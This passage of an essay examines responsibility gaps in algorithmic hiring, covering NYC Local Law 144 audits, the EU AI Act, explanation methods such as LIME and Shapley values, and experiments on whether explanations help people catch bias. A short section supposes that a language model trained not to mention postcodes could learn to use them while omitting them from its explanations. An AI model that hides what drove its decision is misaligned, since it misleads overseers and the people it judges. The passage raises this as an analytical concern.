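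*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor must examine only the tool or the whole process it is part of. An auditor could test the ranking software and never ask what Herbert does with the rankings. The duties fall only on employers, but most employers lease their tools from developers, many of them outside the city's jurisdiction. The employer has to commission the audit, but often neither it nor its auditor can see the training data.

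### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Herbert's company must have its ranking system audited if it rejects everyone the system ranks low, but not if Herbert reads the applications and treats the ranking as one consideration among several. The company itself judges how much weight he gives the ranking, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that judgment. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, calls this a loophole.

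The exemption makes sense only if Herbert would notice a biased ranking, and the law doesn't require anyone to test whether he would. The exemption also leaves him more exposed to blame, because he may rely on a ranking that no independent auditor has checked.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers in late 2023, searching for audits as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

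The 95% of employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it prefers not to publicize. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that have complied. Many of the employers were in the sample because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the pattern may be different for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

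### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by early November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry survey found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed them. *Null Compliance* reports only nine of 386 ratios below 0.80. The results differ partly because the 53% counts audits, each of which contains many ratios and needs only one low one to be included. Gerchick and colleagues also had a later and larger sample.

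Some of the figures mean very little. The law lets employers use invented test data if they don't have enough real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. Three-quarters of the reports used real applications, but the law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think that audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies, probably share some of the same results. If Herbert's company posted an audit like that, April could not tell whether it covered the jobs she had applied for.

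Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a tool selects 200 of 1,000 white men and 18 of 100 Black women. The selection rates are 0.20 and 0.18, and the impact ratio is 0.90. Now suppose that the tool also rejected 50 people whose race and sex are unknown. If they were all Black women, the true selection rate for Black women would be

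18 / (100 + 50) = 0.12

and the impact ratio would be 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.80. It is unlikely that everyone missing belongs to one group, and when they assumed that the missing people resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Companies nonetheless used such audits to reassure people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked information about the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

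### When an audit finds bias

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum score that a tool must reach in its audit. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that, under the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on the results. So an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.50 for Black women and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking other anti-discrimination laws, and an applicant who sued under them could use the published ratio as evidence.

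This gives employers a reason not to publish. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Another employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

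An employer that hides such an audit and keeps using the tool without investigating is clearly at fault, since it knows that some groups are doing much worse than others. But April can't blame it for ignoring an audit she doesn't know exists. In the terms used earlier, this is a failure of investigation and not a responsibility gap, and a law meant to inform applicants should have prevented it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied on complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because an applicant who sees no notice has no particular reason to suspect that software ranked her. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's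 staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of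 how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should lead to more and better audits, but Local Law 144 will still not require employers to fix the bias those audits reveal.

### A standard that laboratories could already meet

The DNA software audits described earlier have a different weakness. ASB 018 is a professional standard, not a law, but forensic laboratories cite it to persuade judges that their evidence is reliable. To find out how much it requires, Jin and colleagues listed every action that laboratories "shall" take under the standard. Where the wording was unclear, they chose the most lenient reading. They then searched five audit reports for passages that could satisfy each requirement, and compared what the laboratories had done with what the standard was meant to achieve.

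All five reports passed, although only one includes a claim of compliance with the standard and three predate it. The laboratories that produced those three could therefore have met the standard without changing anything they did. A stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports, so the study shows only how little the standard can be read to require.

The audits were weakest where the software depends on its user. In a New York City laboratory's audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors to 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people, and several wrong results followed. But laboratories in Florida and Maryland tested the software by giving it the correct number, which analysts don't know in real cases, so these tests didn't measure the effect of such mistakes.

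None of the laboratories set a maximum error rate that the software had to stay under to pass. In Maryland, the software missed people whose DNA was in the sample up to 16% of the time, and wrongly included people whose DNA was not up to 1.3% of the time. The Maryland report concludes that the software performed "as expected", but does not say what error rate would have been too high. A New York report describes false matches as "not a failure" of the software. After several wrong results, a Colorado laboratory advised its analysts to "exhibit caution".

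Advice to be cautious moves responsibility to the analysts without telling them what to do differently. If an analyst later reports a false match, the laboratory can say it warned its staff, and the analyst can say no rule forbade using the software on that sample. If the laboratory had been required to state the highest error rate it would accept, someone would at least have chosen that rate and could be asked to defend it.

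### Developers check themselves under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires a "conformity assessment" before a developer puts a high-risk system on the market. Software that screens or ranks job applicants counts as high-risk. For a hiring system, the developer does the whole assessment itself:

1. It checks that its procedures for managing quality meet the Act's requirements.
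2. It examines the system's technical documentation to see whether the system meets the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system in use, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and enters it in an EU database.

Outside bodies assess some other systems, including certain biometric ones and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

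The obvious drawback of self-assessment is that the developer wants to sell the system it is judging. In other ways the Act is stricter than New York's law. The developer must look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent or reduce them. If it learns that a system on the market does not conform, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall that system. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The developer also has less room to exempt itself. It can argue that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it does only minor preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people, as one that ranks applicants does.

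The developer formally takes responsibility for the system's compliance by signing the declaration. April would then know which company had vouched for the system that rejected her. That is useful, but signing doesn't make the company blameworthy if it assessed the system carefully and still missed the bias.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as lifts from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for uses such as hiring until December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products until August 2, 2028. There is little evidence yet of how well developers will judge their own systems.

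### Annual audits in Illinois

An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. It is the first US state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

New York City forbids employers to use a hiring tool until someone has audited it, whereas these yearly audits of developers may come months after a model's release. The Illinois law is one of several recent state laws that mainly cover the safety practices of frontier developers rather than fairness to job applicants. If April's hiring system ran on a frontier model, the model's developer could pass its audit every year without anyone checking how the system ranks Black women. The firm that built the hiring system would probably not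 need an audit under this law.

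## How could an explanation make the person who decides responsible?

Baum and colleagues propose closing many responsibility gaps by giving the final decision back to a person. The hiring system would only make recommendations, and Herbert, the human in the loop, would decide what to do with each one. If he rejected April, he would be a candidate for direct responsibility. But Baum and colleagues argue that he often could not bear that responsibility without an explanation of why the system recommended rejecting her.

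A person who could have overruled a machine is easy to identify and perhaps too easy to blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while a human operator was supposed to intervene in emergencies. Baum and colleagues call the operator the most salient candidate for blame, though not the only one. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, warns that overseers can become scapegoats if they lack real influence over the outcome or don't understand the decision well enough. If Herbert can do little more than click "approve", his involvement protects the company but doesn't help April.

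### What Herbert knows he is doing

If Herbert follows a biased recommendation from an accredited system, he knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

These are two descriptions of one action. The idea that an action can have several descriptions comes from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In the earlier example of the neighbour electrocuted by a light switch, flicking the switch, turning on the light and electrocuting the neighbour are all one action. The person could know it only under the first two descriptions, so they are not responsible for it under the third. Baum and colleagues' epistemic condition is therefore that a person is responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. They give no general rule for which descriptions are relevant, but suggest that the person's role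 helps determine this. For a human resources manager, "discriminating against an applicant" is surely a relevant description.

An explanation can put Herbert in a position to know that following the recommendation would be discrimination. If it lists April's race and gender among the things that counted against her, he can see this directly. The discrimination is less obvious if the explanation lists proxies, such as her postcode, hobbies and old university. Herbert may still recognise a mostly Black neighbourhood and a historically Black college, or wonder what hobbies have to do with management. Either would give him a reason to be suspicious, and he could then check how the system rated applicants with otherwise similar profiles. If he has never heard that software can discriminate through proxies, he may notice nothing, but then whoever gave him the job without training him may be at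 fault.

Herbert can be responsible for following the ranking without being certain that it depends on race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't know that it is arsenic, but he is no less to blame for poisoning her. Similarly, if Herbert comes to believe that the ranking depends on race and follows it anyway, his lack of proof doesn't excuse him.

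The explanation therefore takes away an excuse that the certificate gave him. If he acts on it and makes April a candidate again, nobody has wronged her, but she can blame him if he ignores it.

### When Herbert disagrees with the ranking

Baum and colleagues' second argument applies even if the system is unbiased. In this version, the system ranks April in its top ten but not in the top three, which it recommends. Herbert has already read the ten applications and put her in his own top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons, and he would change his mind if he learned of a better reason against choosing her.

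The system may be wrong because of a bug or a bias, or it may have found something Herbert missed, for example that people with April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, he can't tell which is true, and Baum and colleagues conclude that whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He can't steer his decision towards the best candidate, or even reliably sabotage the company, because he doesn't know whether hiring April would help or harm it. They argue that he isn't directly responsible for wronging April or for saving his employer from a mistake, because he can't tell which he is doing.

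Baum and colleagues argue that unexplained recommendations are a problem even if such disagreements are rare. A recommendation changes nothing, and so is pointless, when the system agrees with Herbert or when his own reasons are conclusive. It can improve his decision only when the system disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, but in those cases a recommendation without an explanation undermines the responsibility he is there to bear.

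The claim that agreement is pointless seems too strong. Suppose that the question is whether April belongs in the top three, that Herbert gets such questions right 70% of the time and the system 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

Herbert's decision stays the same, but he can be much more confident in it, and might reasonably skip a further round of interviews.

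The same figures support an objection to the other half of the dilemma. When Herbert and the system disagree, the chance that the system is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

A user who knows that a system has a good track record has a reason to follow its recommendation, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Several philosophers think that a good track record is all a user needs. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) quotes Durán and Jongsma's view that a doctor can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by a reliable system, even if nobody can explain how the system arrived at it.

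Baum and colleagues concede that a track record helps where there is one. But if Herbert and the system have equally good records, the calculation gives 50%, which doesn't help him decide whose judgment to trust. A record can also be hard to establish, because it is difficult to tell whether someone picked the best applicant.

A stronger reply would be that a track record can show Herbert that following the system is usually a good bet, but not whether he is discriminating against April in particular. Someone who follows a reliable system without seeing its reasons may be choosing sensibly and still not know the description of his action that matters most to the person affected.

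However, Baum and colleagues stipulate that Herbert knows systems like this one may have hidden biases. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough for responsibility, he is responsible for taking that risk, with or without an explanation. He would then have to show that taking it was reasonable, which is easier with a good certificate. The argument from disagreement is strongest for people who think that responsibility requires knowledge of the particular wrong.

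An employer might also avoid the dilemma by using the software differently. Buijsman suggests avoiding systems whose output is very close to the final decision, so that a person can explain the decision without explaining the software. For example, the software could check that applicants' qualifications are genuine and leave the ranking to Herbert. He could then give his own reasons for rejecting April, and he would have no recommendation to disagree with.

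### Whose reasons, and what kind

If the software does rank people, Herbert needs to know why it ranked April where it did. Philosophers use the word "reason" in two ways. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on, whether or not it is true or relevant. Someone who eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is rich in iron has a motivating reason that is not a normative one. A normative reason can also fail to motivate someone. In an example from the philosopher Parfit, the fact that a canal is frozen is a reason not to jump into it, but it can't influence someone who hasn't noticed the ice.

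April's experience is a normative reason to hire her, even if the system gives it no weight. Her postcode is not a normative reason to reject her, so an explanation that gave only normative reasons would leave it out even if it had moved her down the list, which is what Herbert most needs to know. Baum and colleagues therefore want the explanation to give the system's motivating reasons. They use the term loosely for information that actually contributed to the output, without implying that software is aware of anything.

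With these reasons, Herbert can find out where he and the system disagree. In a disagreement of fact, they differ about what is true. Perhaps he believes that April has more experience than the other candidates, while the system has recorded that she has less. He can settle that by checking her file. In what Baum and colleagues call a disagreement of relation, they have the same facts but differ about how those facts bear on the decision. One may give April's foreign language more weight than the other does. Or one may treat a fact as strengthening, weakening or cancelling the force of another. For example, the pattern of early departures turns several separate reasons to hire April into one reason not to.

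Herbert can't settle a disagreement of relation by checking the file. He has to judge for himself whether the company should mind if a good manager leaves after two years. That judgment is a large part of his job, and if he makes it, he can later defend it to April.

### The bribed place at Yale

A popular alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the facts that would have changed the output. Baum and colleagues use an example based on the 2019 American college admissions scandal to show why they prefer reason explanations. April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and both Herbert and the system have this information. Because of the bribe, the system gives April no credit for Yale and also marks her down for poor character. Herbert also gives her no credit for Yale, but he has low morals and thinks that a rich family willing to pay bribes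 would be an asset to the company.

A counterfactual explanation would be that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. This is true, but Herbert can't tell from it whether the bribe cancelled the credit for Yale, counted against April in its own right, or did both. Suppose Yale is normally worth ten points. Whether the bribe cancels those points or April keeps them and loses ten for bad character, her total is the same, and so is the counterfactual.

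The difference would also matter to a more decent Herbert. He might agree that a bought place at Yale proves nothing about April's ability, yet think it unfair to hold her mother's conduct against her. He could accept a recommendation based on the first reason but should question one based on the second. A reason explanation would let him decide by listing the bribe, the role it played and how much it counted.

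For detecting discrimination, though, a counterfactual explanation may work as well as a reason explanation. If Herbert learns that April would have come third with a different postcode, he can suspect discrimination without knowing whether the system counted the postcode against her directly or gave her less credit for something else because of it. Baum and colleagues allow that other kinds of explanation can make a person responsible if that person interprets them properly. Their case for reason explanations is strongest when Herbert has to weigh the system's considerations against his own.

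### How LIME finds the postcode

Most systems don't come with a list of reasons, so people have to work the reasons out from the system's behaviour. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a well-known method for this, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is designed to work on any model without access to its internals. LIME makes many altered copies of one application, records how the system scores them, and fits a much simpler model to those scores. The simple model only has to imitate the system for applications similar to the original.

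LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the case to explain, here April's application.
- f is the system, and f(x) is the score it gives her.
- g is a simple model. Here it starts from a constant and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each detail of hers that is present.
- π_x(z) measures how similar an altered copy z is to x. The formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
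- L is the total error of g. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the system's score and g's, multiplies it by π_x(z), and adds up the results. Errors on close copies therefore cost more.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the simplest version it is zero if g uses no more than K details, and infinite if it uses more.

Suppose the explanation covers three details of April's application, and switching a detail off means replacing it with a typical applicant's. There are eight possible copies, including the original. If D² is the number of details switched off and σ² is about 1.44, each detail switched off halves a copy's weight.

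| Postcode | College | Experience | Score f | Weight π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April's | April's | April's | 30 | 1 |
| typical | April's | April's | 60 | 1/2 |
| April's | typical | April's | 57 | 1/2 |
| April's | April's | typical | 24 | 1/2 |
| typical | typical | April's | 66 | 1/4 |
| typical | April's | typical | 54 | 1/4 |
| April's | typical | typical | 51 | 1/4 |
| typical | typical | typical | 60 | 1/8 |

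April's postcode costs her 30 points if her college is also on the form, and 9 points if a typical college replaces it. Copies with her own college have twice the weight of the matching copies without it, so the best-fitting amount for the postcode is

2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × (−9) = −23

The same calculation for the college is

2/3 × (−27) + 1/3 × (−6) = −20

Her experience adds 6 points in every case. If K is 2, g can keep only two details, and dropping experience does the least damage to the fit. The result is

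g = 73.3 − 23 (if April's postcode) − 20 (if April's college)

For April, g gives 30.3, close to her real score of 30. Herbert would see that two details lowered her score and that neither has an obvious connection with managing people.

Real applications have too many details for anyone to try every combination, so LIME takes a random sample, often of thousands of copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The program was right 94% of the time, but they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the posts' headers. In the training data, 99% of the examples containing that word were about atheism.

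### From weights to reasons

Baum and colleagues regard LIME's output as a starting point for a reason explanation. Someone still has to work out what the reason is. If LIME highlights the snow in a photograph that a model has labelled "wolf", a person can infer that the model is using snow as evidence of wolves. A postcode is harder to interpret, because the number −23 would be the same whether the postcode lowered April's score by standing in for race, for a long commute or for both.

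The two amounts also don't show how April's postcode and college work together. She would lose 9 points for her postcode alone and 6 for her college alone, but she loses 36 for both, probably because the pair is a much better clue to her race than either is alone. A model that only adds and subtracts fixed amounts can't represent this. Herbert would see two separate penalties, but he needs to know that most of the loss came from the combination.

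Baum and colleagues suggest replacing LIME's simple model with a different simple system that imitates the original for similar cases but has identifiable reasons, each with a role and a strength. They don't build such a system, and they leave open how many reasons to show, since too many would slow Herbert down, and how to choose them, since what is relevant depends partly on what he already knows. They expect he would need to be able to ask for more detail.

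Some of the missing parts now exist in other forms. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, calculate how strongly each unit in a neural network counts for or against a statement, such as "this image shows a 3". To test the method on handwritten digits, they took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and altered their activity to reverse their effect. For nine of the ten digits, the network then always gave a different answer. These strengths are for units inside a network, however, and Herbert needs them for facts about April. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) instead proposes systems that draw conclusions from explicitly stated reasons, so that people can see how rival reasons were balanced.

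Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. On one view, a reason explanation has to show a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective, so whoever gives one must be able to say why a consideration should count. Herbert can't learn from LIME why a manager's postcode should matter. On another view, motivating reasons depend on causal states of the decision-maker, and Graff doubts that anything in a black-box model could amount to treating a fact as counting in favour of something. He would call LIME's output a causal explanation, and warns that calling it a reason explanation may lead people to rely on it too much. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and two co-authors have since defended the idea that AI systems can have reasons. Their argument starts from the fact that we use these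 systems because they work so well.

A causal explanation is enough in April's case, whichever side of this dispute is right, because Herbert can suspect discrimination once he knows that her postcode and college lowered her score. Graff's objection matters more when Herbert has to weigh the system's considerations against his own, because he may assume that a number has a sensible rationale when it has none.

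In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) draw the more radical conclusion that people should ask for normative reasons instead of motivating ones. They think methods like LIME are meant to provide motivating reasons but can't. They compare asking for normative reasons to an appeal, in which a court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover what really moved her. On this view, the company would owe April a good justification for the ranking, whatever went on inside the software.

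That works well for a queue for kidney transplants, one of their own examples, where the main question is whether the order is fair. It works less well for discrimination. The company could perhaps find respectable grounds for rejecting April, such as a gap in her experience, but if she ranked too low because of her race, those grounds are not why she lost the job. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Racial bias seems to be a similar exception, so someone still has to find out what influenced the ranking.

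### When a human in the loop is the wrong answer

Baum and colleagues claim only that having a human decide with an explanation is one good way to ensure that someone is responsible, and in some settings perhaps the only way. They make exceptions for trivial choices, such as which film to watch, and for much safer self-driving cars that have no time to hand over control, but not for autonomous weapons. They think the stakes with weapons are too high for the benefits of full automation to outweigh the loss of a directly responsible person.

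Time can run short in hiring as well. If 2,000 people apply and Herbert spends five minutes on each recommendation and its explanation, he needs about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. If the company gives him two days, he will have to approve most of the rejections unread. The explanation of April's ranking is then on his computer, but he has not read it, and she has more reason to blame the managers who set his timetable than to blame him.

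## Do explanations let people catch wrong decisions in practice?

The evidence so far suggests that explanations don't reliably help people catch wrong decisions. In experiments with biased systems, people who saw an explanation often followed the system anyway, and in one experiment the explanations made people's decisions less fair. Baum and colleagues' argument depends on explanations being accurate and on people using them well, and there are problems with both. Some critics also think explanations could lead people to blame the wrong party.

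### Blaming the software, or the applicant

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explaining a system could obscure who is responsible for it. They focus on explanations produced after an opaque system has made a decision, such as those from LIME.

Lima and colleagues start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons behind what someone did. If a system appears to give reasons, and the reasons are bad, people may blame the system. Suppose the company writes to April that the software marked her down for her postcode and her college. She might well be angry at the software, because the letter mentions neither the developer nor the managers who bought it. Lima and colleagues add that an explanation can make a system seem more capable and its decisions more deliberate,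 and people tend to blame capable and deliberate agents more.

The evidence that explanations make people blame algorithms more is indirect. People do blame algorithms, and in one study they blamed systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. But such findings hold with or without an explanation, and Lima and colleagues infer that explanations would increase the blame. Explanations might also reduce it. A list of penalties for postcodes and colleges could remind April that she is dealing with a machine, and that a person chose to give it postcodes. The effect probably depends largely on what the explanation includes. If the letter also named the firm that chose the inputs, it would be harder to treat the software as the culprit.

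Lima and colleagues also worry that explanations could shift blame onto the people a system judges. Supporters of counterfactual explanations say these give people some control by showing them what to change. If April learns that she would have got an interview with a different postcode, others may think she could have done something about it. But she can't reasonably be expected to move house to get an interview. Telling someone that they were refused a loan because they have too little collateral doesn't help if they can't get more. Lima and colleagues point out that in the United States a worker who alleges intentional discrimination has to prove it. If an explanation seems to give April the evidence, she may have to prove the discrimination herself, although she neither controls nor understands the system.

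Lima and colleagues' remaining objection is that developers have the power to decide what an explanation contains, so they can choose one that draws attention away from their own part, which would be a form of the agency laundering described earlier. Lima and colleagues would keep explanations, but they would prefer systems simple enough for people to follow directly, along with regulation that stops developers escaping responsibility. Their objection has less force against Baum and colleagues' proposal, in which Herbert gets the explanation before he decides. He is then an obvious human candidate for blame, and the danger is that he is blamed too much.

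### Three measurements of one postcode

An explanation can also mislead Herbert if it is wrong about the system, or if it is accurate but he misunderstands it. There are several respectable ways to measure how much April's postcode counted against her, and they can give very different answers.

In the earlier example, April scored 30. She would have scored 60 with a typical postcode, 57 with a typical college and 66 with both. The simplest way to measure the effect of her postcode is to replace only the postcode, which gives −30. LIME gives −23 because it also gives some weight to the postcode's effect when her college is replaced.

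A third method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. The method starts from a typical application, swaps in April's details one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in the score when her postcode goes in. Her postcode lowers the score by 9 points if it goes in before her college and by 30 if it goes in afterwards, so the average change is −19.5.

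Suppose instead that the system treats either her postcode or her college as a sufficient sign that she is Black. It then scores her 30 if either is on the form and 66 only if both are replaced.

| Method | Effect of postcode, first system | Effect of postcode, second system |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the postcode only | −30 | 0 |
| LIME | −23 | −12 |
| Shapley values | −19.5 | −18 |

These numbers are all correct. In the second system, replacing only her postcode doesn't change her score, because her college is enough to keep it at 30, and replacing only her college doesn't change it either. If Herbert's company used this method, he would see a zero beside each factor and conclude that neither had affected her score, although together they lowered it by 36 points. A developer that didn't want to alarm its customers could choose this method and report the results honestly, which supports Lima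 and colleagues' complaint about who controls the explanation.

The difficulty remains even with a better method. A third system might subtract 18 points for April's postcode and another 18 for her college. Its Shapley values would be −18 and −18, the same as in the second system. But a typical postcode would raise her score to 48 in the third system and leave it at 30 in the second. If applicants need 45 points for an interview, a typical postcode would get her one under the third system but not the second, and Herbert can't tell from the explanation which system he is looking at.

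This happens because the explanation contains much less information than the system. If an application has ten details, and each can be April's own or a typical applicant's, there are

2^10 = 1,024

possible versions, each with its own score. An explanation that gives a starting value and one number for each detail contains only 11 numbers. It has to leave out most of what the system does, however carefully someone calculates it.

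Herbert may not need the rest. He can be to blame for following the ranking once he has good reason to suspect it, and two of the three methods would give him such a reason in all three systems. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends imperfect explanations along similar lines, though his subject is AI in science. People may be unsure which factors produced an opaque system's output, but Peters points out that some uncertainty is inevitable even when humans do all the research, because any inference from evidence can go wrong. He thinks explanations can still give reasons that publicly justify an output.

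That seems right about explanations that raise an alarm. If the alarm is false, Herbert loses an hour checking April's file. An explanation that wrongly shows nothing suspicious is more dangerous, because it lets him say he looked at the reasons and they seemed fine, which is the same excuse an auditor's certificate would give him.

### When the system writes out its reasons

A hiring system built on a language model can explain its decisions in ordinary sentences, which Herbert would find easier to read than a table of penalties. But the model generates those sentences too, and they may leave out whatever determined the decision.

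Training could make this worse. If a developer penalised the model whenever an explanation mentioned a postcode, the model might learn to use postcodes without mentioning them, and Herbert would lose the clue he needs most.

Researchers are also trying to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes such tools as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An employer that rents a model from another company would also usually have no access to the model's internal activity.

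### Women's colleges and loan decisions

Even an accurate explanation helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of Herbert's situation in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 people recruited online to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model deliberately biased against women. The model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay.

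Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges. This is the same kind of proxy as April's old university. About three-fifths of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant. The model was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the bars directly from its weights, so the problems described in the previous sections didn't arise. Participants judged ten applicants before anyone mentioned fairness to them.

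When the chart showed that gender affected the model's prediction, people rated its fairness almost a full point lower on a five-point scale than people who saw gender but no chart. But they also accepted fewer women. The explanation caused a 13-percentage-point drop in the share of women they expected to repay, and hardly changed the share of men.

When the chart showed a penalty for a women's college, people did not rate the model as less fair, and they accepted 7 percentage points fewer women. Their comments suggest this was because the chart led some of them to agree with the model about the universities. Without the chart, participants relied on their own opinions of the universities, and some said they had never heard of one. With it, one participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suspect that explanations help people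 rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it.

This gives us less reason to expect that Herbert would recognise a historically Black college in an explanation and become suspicious. He might instead conclude that the college isn't very good.

Between the two rounds of ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also got a chart of which colleges were associated with women. People who already had explanations and received both pieces of information recognised the bias and accepted 10 percentage points more women than before. Without explanations, the same information made people more aware of the bias but did not significantly change how equally they treated women and men. People therefore seem to have needed to know both that the model was biased and where the bias entered a particular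 decision.

The improvement mostly undid the damage that the explanations had done. People who had both the explanations and the warnings did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. One participant defended the model even after the warning, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Explanations did make people's predictions slightly more accurate, but accuracy was a poor test of whether people caught the model's bias. The researchers had added genders to real loan records so that women repaid less often, which meant that anyone who followed the bias was more likely to be counted as correct. An employer would have the same problem if it judged its hiring system by the choices of biased managers.

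The experiment is only a limited guide to Herbert. The participants were not loan officers, no one's loan depended on their answers, and they judged applicants one at a time without seeing the whole pool. A trained human resources manager who knows about proxies might do better. In every condition, people working with the model made fairer decisions than the model alone. Their involvement helped the women, but it helped less when an explanation was added.

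Baum and colleagues want an explanation to make Herbert responsible, and they hope that he will then decide well. The results also suggest that it can do the first without the second. The participants who saw that gender counted had the knowledge that responsibility requires. If they rejected a woman because of her gender, they could be to blame, so the explanation would have closed the gap without helping her. It is harder to say whether the participants who saw only the colleges were responsible. All the evidence was on the screen, but if most people fail to see what it means, it is doubtful that these participants were in a position to know. The chart of colleges would probably have changed that, and the employer is the one who can provide it.

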